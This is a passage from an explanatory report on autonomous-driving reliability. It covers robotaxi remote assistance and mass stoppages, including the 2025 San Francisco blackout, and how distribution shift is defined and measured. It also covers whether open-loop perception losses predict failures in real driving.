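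Results on real vehicle-to-vehicle recordings also depend on the method. *CoST* (2025) reports that delay notably reduces the accuracy of both early and late fusion. Its own network still scores 66.0 under a strict matching rule with noisy delays of 100 ms, which is higher than the competing methods score without delay.

Results from planning tests are much more reassuring. In *Defer to Plan* (2026), roadside data that arrived 600 ms late increased the average error in the planned path by 2.3%, and severe position noise increased it by 4.0%. The planner in *OmniV2X* (2026) had an average error of 0.853 m with an added 500 ms delay, and 0.869 m when 30% of the shared objects were missing and the rest were 0.5 m out of place. Both errors were close to the result on the original data.

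These planners may have learned to rely less on late data, as *Defer to Plan* suggests. But both tests are open-loop and average over all the driving in a recording. On most stretches of road, a car needs no help from a roadside sensor, so even useless messages would barely change the average. The average could still include a large error at the one junction where a lorry hides a pedestrian, so it doesn't contradict the collisions that Guo and colleagues found.

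A simple safeguard is to discard messages above a certain age and drive on the car's own sensors. This works only if the car's network then performs as well as one built without sharing. BEVFusion fails a similar requirement when it loses its LiDAR. Position errors need a separate check, such as comparing where the car and the sender place objects that both detect.

Wu and colleagues describe today's automated vehicles as solitary, so a broken link to other vehicles does not yet affect most of them. Losing the link to remote staff matters much more.

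### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo robotaxi encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote operations team. An agent suggests an action, and the vehicle's software accepts or rejects it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

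Waymo's February 2026 account of its remote assistance, *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), reported about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Sharing agents works well when vehicles get into difficulty at different times, but badly when one event affects hundreds of them at once, much as redundant sensors fail together when they share a cause of failure.

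The delay on the link is a smaller concern for this kind of advice. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) gives averages of about 150 ms for agents in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 3.5 m in 250 ms, which would matter if the agent were steering, but a vehicle waiting at a junction loses only a quarter of a second. Senator Markey's office investigated seven operators and found that companies set their own limits for this delay.

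Remote staff can also give wrong advice. All seven companies told the inquiry that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but US crash investigators reported that a remote agent told a Waymo vehicle to pass a school bus with its lights flashing. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) therefore argues that regulators should judge the safety of the robotaxi and its remote assistant together.

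### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions, many with their hazard lights flashing, and other drivers had to steer around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

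According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

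City supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services at least three times. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, and police or fire crews moved at least two of these. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to reply, taking almost an hour in one case.

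SFCTA counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The larger number may count some vehicles more than once. Waymo apologised at the hearing but would not say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic or how many vehicles each remote agent covered.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many requests at once and should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles got into trouble. The 7,000 crossings partly support this diagnosis, since they show that the vehicles could usually handle a dark signal. But the software controlled when the cars requested confirmation and where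 they waited for the answer, so their design also contributed to the jam.

### Overloaded staff or a broken network?

Waymo has confirmed that requests for help overwhelmed its staff, but not that its vehicles lost their mobile connection. Axios reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and that several experts suspected this had cut the robotaxis off from remote staff.

Before Waymo published its account, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, offered several possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, all of which he labelled as speculation. The network might have failed, the vehicles might have rejected every suggestion they received, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly.

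Waymo's account makes a complete loss of communication unlikely. A backlog can form only if requests reach the staff, and Waymo also says it directed the fleet to pull over. Some vehicles in badly affected districts may still have lost their signal and been delayed further. Waymo has not published records of each vehicle's connection and waiting time, which would show whether this happened.

The remedy depends on whether a vehicle has lost its signal or is waiting in a queue for remote staff. More staff would shorten the queue but could not help a vehicle without a signal. A second mobile network would restore that vehicle's connection, but its request might then only join the queue.

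### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published its request rates, so here is an invented example. Suppose vehicles send 60 requests a minute and agents answer 40. The number waiting after t minutes is

B(t) = (60 − 40) · t

After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting. Staff answer 40 requests a minute, so a vehicle that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes, even if its question takes seconds to answer. If new requests then fall to 20 a minute, the backlog takes another 30 minutes to clear.

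The queue would stay short below 40 requests a minute. A service can therefore run smoothly for months with little spare capacity and then fail within half an hour. Real queues may grow faster than this one because a waiting robotaxi can block others, which then send requests too. Smith noted that some stalled Waymos were blocking each other, and that staff might need to free certain vehicles first.

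Waymo could stop the backlog by employing 50% more agents or by having its vehicles send them a third fewer questions. Suspending new trips early, as Koopman recommended, also reduces the number of questions. Triage lets staff deal with a car in front of an ambulance before one in a quiet side street, though it does not shorten the queue.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests its vehicles send to remote staff. It began sending vehicles information about power outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights less hesitantly. It also told the hearing that it had improved training for its emergency hotline staff and introduced a form of triage. With fewer confirmations, more depends on the vehicle's own decisions at each junction. The outage information is itself a fleet update, so it must reach the vehicles before any network failure.

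In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Such backups would not help when a vehicle needs more than remote advice. In August 2025, a Waymo vehicle could not get past traffic slowed by a fire beside a Californian freeway, despite remote assistance. According to Blasting News, a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

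### Other fleet-wide stops

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had clearer cases of lost communication. On 18 May 2022 it lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*, which draws on reporting by Wired. On 28 June, nearly 60 vehicles stopped over a 90-minute period. They had lost contact with a Cruise server, according to internal messages quoted by SFist (2022). An anonymous employee told the state regulator that the company lost contact with driverless vehicles "with regularity", according to Data Center Dynamics.

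A server can fail while the mobile network is working, so a second network operator would not have prevented the June stop. The network itself seems to have been the problem in August 2023, when about ten Cruise cars stopped at a San Francisco junction. Autobody News' *Cruise Explains Driverless Robotaxi Traffic Fiasco in San Francisco* reports that poor cellular connections hindered staff trying to redirect the cars. Cruise considered building its own mobile network for the city.

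The largest robotaxi stoppage reported in China began in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on city roads, some on elevated expressways. Caixin Global (2026) puts the local fleet at over 1,000 and reports minor collisions. Police found no injuries. Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A message on one passenger's screen read that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come after ten.

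The cause remains uncertain. Police cited only a "system failure". That passenger recalled that customer service had blamed a network fault, and 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped automatically. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Either a lost connection or a faulty software update would explain why so many cars stopped at once.

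Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day and returned to some outer districts in August. In the meantime, China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July.

Robotaxis can also stop for more ordinary reasons. On 4 July 2026, Waymos got stuck in holiday gridlock and had battery failures, according to *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026).

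A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require automated vehicles to rely on their on-board systems to respond safely when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Stopping in a traffic lane might not be enough. Smith argues that a vehicle that pauses there to wait for advice may not have reached a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state expected of a driverless system. The vehicle would need to find a safer place to stop without remote help.

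## How is distribution shift defined and measured?

A vehicle that has lost its radio link can rely only on its own neural networks, which work best on data like their training data. Researchers describe how new data differ from the training data by treating both as samples from probability distributions.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct output for it, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The training data come from a distribution P(x, y), and the data in use come from Q(x, y). Each distribution factors in two ways:

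P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, so P(x) changes, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. A car records more images of wet roads in a rainy autumn, but the correct label for a pedestrian in those images is still "pedestrian".

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Pedestrians are much rarer on a motorway than in a city centre, for example, but they look the same.

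In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different output. Tian (2024) calls this "posterior drift" in *Lecture 2*. For example, a driver at a red light may turn right after stopping in most of the United States, but in New York City only where a sign allows it.

Label shift also changes the best answer for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a faint shape at night is 20 times as common in images with a pedestrian as in images without one. If 5% of city images and 0.5% of motorway images contain a pedestrian, an image with this shape contains one 51% of the time in the city and 9% of the time on the motorway. A car whose detector learned its confidence values in the city would therefore brake too readily on the motorway.

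### When only the mix of conditions changes

A model's average error can rise even if it performs exactly as before in each condition. Suppose a detector makes errors on 2% of images of dry roads and 12% of images of wet roads. If 5% of driving is on wet roads, its overall error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%

In a city where 40% of driving is on wet roads, it is

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 12% = 6%

An engineer can predict the 6% from separate figures for dry and wet roads, but not from the overall figure of 2.5% alone. The prediction assumes that wet roads in both cities look alike. If the second city's roads flood and the test data contain no standing water, the 12% no longer applies.

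Importance weighting makes the same correction for individual examples. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Each wet clip then counts 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 times, and each dry clip 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 times. An engineer can apply these weights to test results to predict the error in the new city without labelling images there. Applying them during training makes errors on wet roads count for more.

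The weights make estimates noisier because a few clips count for so much. The number of equally weighted clips that would give about the same precision is

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 clips, 50 of them wet, this comes to about 280. If the archive held only one snowy clip and 40% of driving in the new city were on snow, that clip would have a weight of 400 and determine 40% of the estimate.

Without any snowy clips in the training data, P(x) is zero for snowy images and the weight is undefined. An engineer can't use the dry and wet clips to test how the model handles snow or train it to do so, however they are weighted. Even for conditions in the training data, weighting may do little for a large network. If the network already fits almost every training example, there is little error left to correct by giving some of them more weight.

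### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in new conditions. It applies to yes-or-no classifiers. They call the labelled training setting the source, S, and the new setting the target, T. For every model h in a chosen class of models, such as all networks with a given architecture, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

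ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

Here ε_T is the target error and ε_S is the source error, which an engineer can estimate from labelled data.

The divergence d(S, T) compares how often pairs of models disagree in the two settings. Half of d is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates over all pairs of models in the class. If two detectors in the class disagree on 1% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, ½ d is therefore at least 0.29. Estimating d requires images from both settings but no labels.

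The square-root term allows for error in that estimate, which uses m unlabelled images from each setting. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible the class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the models can give every possible combination of labels.

Finally, λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single model in the class could achieve. Concept shift makes λ large. Suppose the correct action differs between two cities in 10% of scenes, and these scenes are equally common in both. A model that cannot tell which city it is in will get each of these scenes wrong in at least one city, so λ is at least 0.10.

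For a deep network, the bound rarely gives a usable number. If v is 10 million, a modest assumption for a large network, and m is 1 million, the square-root term is about 68, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 900 billion images from each setting. The divergence is also likely to be close to its maximum of 2, because such a flexible class probably contains two networks that disagree on nearly all foggy images and almost no clear ones. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, and with those labels an engineer can measure the target error directly.

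### Distances between datasets

A more practical way to compare two datasets is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Ben-David and colleagues show how to convert its error rate into a simpler divergence. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction e of an equal mix of images from both datasets, then

d = 2 · (1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has e = 0.5, so d = 0. One that is wrong 20% of the time gives d = 1.2, and a perfect one gives d = 2.

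Other measures compare features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each image. The Fréchet distance summarises each dataset's features by their mean μ and covariance Σ:

F = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ in two datasets, the squared Fréchet distance between Gaussians fitted to the datasets is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². It is zero whenever the means and standard deviations match, even if the distributions have different shapes.

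The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a similarity function k, which is typically near 1 for similar features and near 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are features of images from one dataset, and b and b′ are from the other. If both datasets have the same distribution, images are as similar across datasets as within them, and the result is zero.

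A large distance need not mean a large drop in performance, because these measures do not account for which features the model uses. Suppose a detector classifies using one feature, which averages +2 for pedestrians and −2 for background, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. With the cut-off at zero and equal numbers of both, it is wrong 2.3% of the time. Adding 10 to a feature that the detector does not use raises F by 100 and leaves the error unchanged. Adding 1 to the feature that it uses raises F by only 1, but the error rises to 8%. Similarly, a classifier might separate two fleets' images perfectly by the shape of the bonnet at the bottom of the picture, which may not affect detection.

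The drop in task performance is the most direct measure, but it requires labels from the new setting, and its size depends on the reference score. One possible reference is the model's score on its original test set, but this comparison mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. Another is the score of a second model trained on the new data and evaluated on the same test set.

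### Weather and light

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 images of Swiss roads taken in fog, in rain, in snow and at night, about 1,000 for each condition. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes.

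A network called HRNet, trained on the clear-weather street scenes of Cityscapes, scored 80.4 on that dataset but only 35.3 on ACDC. After training on ACDC's 1,600 training images, it scored 75.0 there. This recovered 88% of the loss, close to the nine tenths recovered in FogDrive's simulated dense fog. But ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in camera and country, so some of the loss is not due to weather.

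Sakaridis and colleagues also trained another network, DeepLabv3+, on each condition separately and tested every version on all four. The table gives the mIoU scores.

| Tested in | Trained on clear daytime (Cityscapes) | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
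| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

The network trained on fog scores 28 points lower at night than in fog, while the one trained at night scores about the same in both. Compared with a network trained on the condition being tested, the fog-trained network is 18.5 points worse at night, and the night-trained network is 10.2 points worse in fog. The Fréchet distance and MMD are the same from fog to night as from night to fog, so they could not predict this difference.

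Training on foggy daytime images also raised the night score from 25.0 to 40.7. These images show no darkness, so the Cityscapes network probably scored poorly at night partly because the camera and streets were unfamiliar.

For *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used the CARLA simulator to generate driving scenes in which weather and time of day vary while the sensors stay the same. They trained networks on clear daytime scenes only.

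| Task | Clear daytime | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | 83.6 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 42.8 |
| Object detection (mAP) | 46.9 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 15.4 |

The segmentation score falls by 35% in rain and 25% in fog, while the detection score falls by 12% in rain and 55% in fog, so which weather is the larger shift depends on the task. One possible reason is that rain changes the appearance of the road and sky, which make up much of what a segmentation network has to label, while fog hides the distant objects that a detector has to find. Sun and colleagues found similar trends on BDD100K, a dataset of real driving. The 2026 FogDrive results show that newer detectors remain sensitive to fog.

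### Countries, cars and road layouts

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained a LiDAR detector on each of five driving datasets and tested it on the others. On unobstructed cars within 30 m in Waymo's American recordings, the detector trained on the German KITTI dataset had an average precision of 11.9, compared with 85.3 for the one trained on Waymo data.

The German-trained detector mostly found the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. A Volkswagen Golf, the best-selling car in Germany, is about 4 m long, while the best-selling vehicle in the United States, a Ford pickup, is over 5 m. If a box is 20% too short and 10% too small in width and height, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65%. That is below KITTI's 70% threshold, so the car counts as missed even if the box is perfectly placed.

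When Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true size, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. Resizing the cars in the German training data to the average American size and retraining instead raised the score to 53.3. The two datasets also use different LiDARs, but that difference evidently mattered much less than car size for nearby cars.

Car size also shows how the kinds of shift overlap. A LiDAR behind a car captures little more than its rear, so the detector has to estimate the length from the cars in its training data. Long vehicles are more common in the United States, so the best estimate for the same points is a longer box there, and a change in P(y) also changes P(y | x). The effect on driving may be smaller than the effect on detection scores, since following a car mainly requires locating its rear bumper.

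A detector can score higher after a change of city and sensor. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. When they measured overlap from above, it scored 73.4 on nuScenes and 89.0 on the Lyft dataset from California, probably because Lyft's denser LiDAR made the test easier. A detector trained on Lyft scored 90.2 on the same Lyft test, so training on nuScenes instead lowered the score by only about one point. When they measured overlap in 3D, which also includes height, the nuScenes-trained detector scored 38.2 on Lyft and the Lyft-trained detector scored 87.3.

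As in the German-American comparison, the LiDAR may not have been the main problem in the 2025 taxi and bus tests by Tanaka and colleagues. One object class accounted for most of the gap in those tests.

Planners can fail on an unfamiliar road layout even when their perception is perfect. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) trained several planners in one simulated town without roundabouts and tested them on five roundabout routes, ten times each. Learning by Cheating, a planner that uses camera images, completed 8% of the runs without a violation. A version that received the exact state of the scene from the simulator completed none without a violation. Better sensors would not have helped that version. Importance weighting could not have helped either, because the training data contained no roundabouts to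 weight more heavily.

A planner that judged each path by how likely an expert was to drive it completed 20%. Filos and colleagues raised this to 42% by training several such models, scoring each path by the lowest rating any model gave it, and choosing the path with the highest score. This avoids paths that one model happens to rate highly in a scene that none of the models has learned to judge.

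Larger datasets may reduce such failures, as Zheng and colleagues found for two scenario types absent from training, though only in open-loop tests.

### Does accuracy in one setting predict accuracy in another?

For photographs of single objects, a classifier's accuracy on the original test set often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers on the original ImageNet test set and on several newer sets of unaltered images. One of these, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure. All the ordinary classifiers did worse on it, but their accuracy on the original set explained almost all the variation in their new scores (r² = 1.00 after rounding). For three other sets, r² was between 0.83 and 0.95.

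A model can therefore improve on shifted data simply by being more accurate everywhere. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Effective robustness is acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same original accuracy would have. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with those original accuracies would score 70% and 82% on the shifted data, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −6, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

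Performance on street scenes in bad weather seems less predictable. Of the four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained separately on Cityscapes and ACDC, HRNet scored highest on ACDC when trained on ACDC and lowest when trained only on Cityscapes. They suspect that it had overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but a high score in clear weather does not guarantee a good ranking in fog or at night.

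### Does robustness to synthetic corruption carry over to natural shift?

Taori and colleagues found little evidence that robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural shifts in image classification. If it did, researchers could test models on computer-generated corruptions instead of waiting for bad weather. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on blurred images gave models no substantial effective robustness to new datasets. Only training on much more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the effect was small. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

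But ImageNetV2 is a poor test of whether synthetic fog predicts real fog, because its photographs were not chosen for bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the relationship more directly by comparing the scores of Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images, at severity level 3, with their scores on ACDC's real images.

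| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute on average but not for every condition. Networks' scores in synthetic fog explain only about 12% of the variation in their scores in real fog (0.349²), less than their scores in synthetic frost do. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption lightens images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison on the same datasets, so it adds little independent support.

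The correlation of 0.759 uses raw scores, so networks that are better at segmentation in general could produce it without being any more robust. If clean accuracy has the same correlation c with both the synthetic and the real scores, the correlation that remains after allowing for it is

r = (0.759 − c²) / (1 − c²)

With c = 0.6, r is still 0.62, but with c = 0.85 it falls to 0.13. Agnihotri and colleagues did not make this correction. HRNet's poor score on ACDC suggests that c may not be very high for these networks, in which case much of the correlation would remain. But even the uncorrected correlation for fog is too weak for a developer choosing a network for a foggy city to skip testing in real fog.

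## Do losses measured on recordings predict failures while driving?

Images of real fog can show how accurate a network is in fog, but not whether a car steered by that network would stay on the road. Most of the losses reported so far come from open-loop tests, in which the model's steering does not affect the next frame.

### Shift caused by the model's own actions

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau described a car whose neural network had learned to steer from a human driver. According to *DART* (2017), a paper on learning by imitation, the car would drift towards the edge of the road and could not recover. Careful drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so their recordings contain few views from the edge and few examples of how to get back. The model's own actions cause this covariate shift by taking the car into situations that are rare in the recordings.

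An average error on a recording can hide steering errors that build up while driving. Suppose networks A and B both misjudge the angle of the front wheels by 1° in every frame. A errs alternately to the left and right, while B always errs to the left. Their average errors are identical, but A's car only wobbles. If B never corrects itself, a car with 2.8 m between its axles follows a circle with a radius of about 160 m. At 20 km/h, it is 0.4 m off its path after two seconds and 1.5 m off after four. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with the same prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive.

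Errors can also make further errors more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out that after one mistake a model may receive inputs unlike any in its training data. Let ε be the chance of a wrong decision on familiar input and T the number of decisions in a drive. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, and the expected number of wrong decisions is about

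εT² / 2

With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, that is about 5 wrong decisions in a 10-second drive and 20 in a 20-second drive. A model that recovered at once would make only εT wrong decisions, which is 0.1 and 0.2 for the same drives. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the same two growth rates, and notes that a model can achieve the slower rate if an expert corrects it in the situations its own decisions lead to. Real driving usually falls between the two, because many small errors are easy to undo.

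Current models can still fail in this way. *AutoE2E* (Autoware Foundation Robotaxi Working Group, 2026) describes an open-source end-to-end model that receives camera images, a map, a route and the car's own motion over the past 6.4 seconds. In an open-loop comparison, the baseline version's planned path was on average 0.85 m from the human driver's over three seconds, and its error at three seconds was the fourth lowest of eight models. The group then tested this version by having it drive in five scenes in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. It hit nothing, but in four of the scenes it left the road after 2.5 to 4.1 seconds, without any sensor fault.

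The group traced the failure to the record of how fast the car had been turning. In recordings, a turning car usually keeps turning for a moment, so continuing the recent turn is a good guess. But when the model drives, the record includes the model's own errors. If the car turns slightly by mistake, the model continues the turn and it grows. When the group replayed the data with the turning record set to zero, the planned path stayed within about 2° of straight, even where the car had drifted 5° to 10° off its lane.

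The group has not yet tested the model driving without the turning record, so it has a plausible diagnosis but no proven fix. It also reports no driving test of its fine-tuned version, which had a lower open-loop error of 0.74 m. Five scenes are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a model with a respectable open-loop score can still leave the road almost immediately.

Open-loop scores can mislead for other reasons too. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, note that recordings are almost entirely uneventful, so ordinary driving dominates the average. Errors of equal size can also have very different consequences, since moving one lane to the left may be safe when moving one to the right would hit another car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop scores often penalise safe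 choices for differing from the human driver's, and that recorded road users do not react to the car.

### Seventy-two corruptions on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) investigated how badly a ranking of corruptions made on recordings would mislead an engineer, which the evidence above does not show. They applied 41 camera corruptions and 31 LiDAR corruptions first to a recording and then to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h. The test site was a 450 m public street with three bends, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the right-hand lane.

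The study tested two driving systems. One is an end-to-end network with eight main layers that steers from camera images. It resembles NVIDIA's 2016 system and was trained on 150 drives on the same street. The other is Autoware Mini, a modular stack that uses LiDAR. Its detector, which uses geometry and no learned model, removes the ground from the point cloud, groups the remaining points into clusters and draws a box around each one. The planner then steers around the boxes.

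For the open-loop test, Lambertenghi and colleagues used a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. They compared each system's output on corrupted data with its output on clean data. For the camera network, they measured the change in steering. For the LiDAR stack, they measured the share of the original detections that remained.

On the road, a computer in the car corrupted the sensor data before they reached the driving software. The team began with the strongest level of each corruption and tried weaker levels only after a failure. A run failed if the steering was too erratic to begin the run, or if the car turned too much or too little, left the road, or touched an obstacle such as a parked car. The team did roughly one run for each combination of corruption and level it tried, 119 in all.

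A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the camera network's steering error on the recording and its failure rate on the road was 0.56. The correlation between the LiDAR stack's lost detections and its failure rate was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.61. Errors in the position of the surviving LiDAR boxes had an even weaker correlation with failures, 0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

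Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five worst combinations of corruption and level in each test. The two lists had no combinations in common for the camera network and two in common for the LiDAR stack. An engineer who used the recording to choose a few corruptions for road tests would therefore have missed most of the worst ones.

### Small losses that caused failures

The table below shows some of the camera results. It gives the typical error in degrees of steering-wheel angle, converted from the study's squared errors in radians, at the level where the error was largest.

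| Camera corruption | Steering error on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 138° | Too erratic to begin at the four strongest levels |
| Raindrops | 79° | Passed at the strongest level |
| Histogram equalisation (altered contrast) | 65° | Passed at the strongest level, with unsteady steering |
| JPEG compression | 49° | Turned too sharply at the three strongest levels |
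| Glass blur | 41° | Turned too sharply at the three strongest levels |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges) | 18° | Collided at the strongest level, after 96% of the route |

Snowflakes did great harm both on the recording and while driving, so the recorded test had some predictive value. But raindrops changed the steering on the recording almost twice as much as glass blur did, and only the car with glass blur failed. One likely reason is where the errors occurred. Most of the camera failures clustered at the start, in the middle and near the end of the route. A car has room to recover from a steering error on a clear straight, but may not have enough room after a smaller error at a bend beside parked cars.

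A small average error can also include brief, large errors. With all but one of the camera corruptions, at least one steering command on the recording was wrong by a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel or more, even where the average error was tiny.

The LiDAR results contain sharper contrasts. The retention figures are averages over the three levels.

| LiDAR corruption | Detections kept on the recording | Weakest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
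|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed field of view | 38.0% | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Stronger point thinning | 73.9% | Not driven | Not driven | Passed |
| Fewer beams | 75.1% | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Impulse noise | 96.5% | Collision | Turned too little | Collision |
| Mild point thinning | 96.7% | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Noise on individual objects | 97.0% | Collision | Collision | Collision |

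(The text of the study numbers the LiDAR levels in the opposite direction from its results table. The order here follows the results table, which fits the rule of starting with the strongest level.)

A corruption that barely lowers accuracy in a detection benchmark can coincide with a crash in a different system. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, mild thinning of the point cloud lowered BEVFusion's accuracy by less than one point. In the driving system, the same kind of thinning removed only about 3% of the detections but still led to collisions at two levels. Stronger thinning removed about 26% and led to no collisions, even at full strength.

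Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that flickering detections explain many of these failures. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the list of detected objects and then reappeared. When a parked car vanishes from the list, the planner may start to steer back into the space the car occupies, then swerve around it when it reappears, so the planner may never settle on a stable path.

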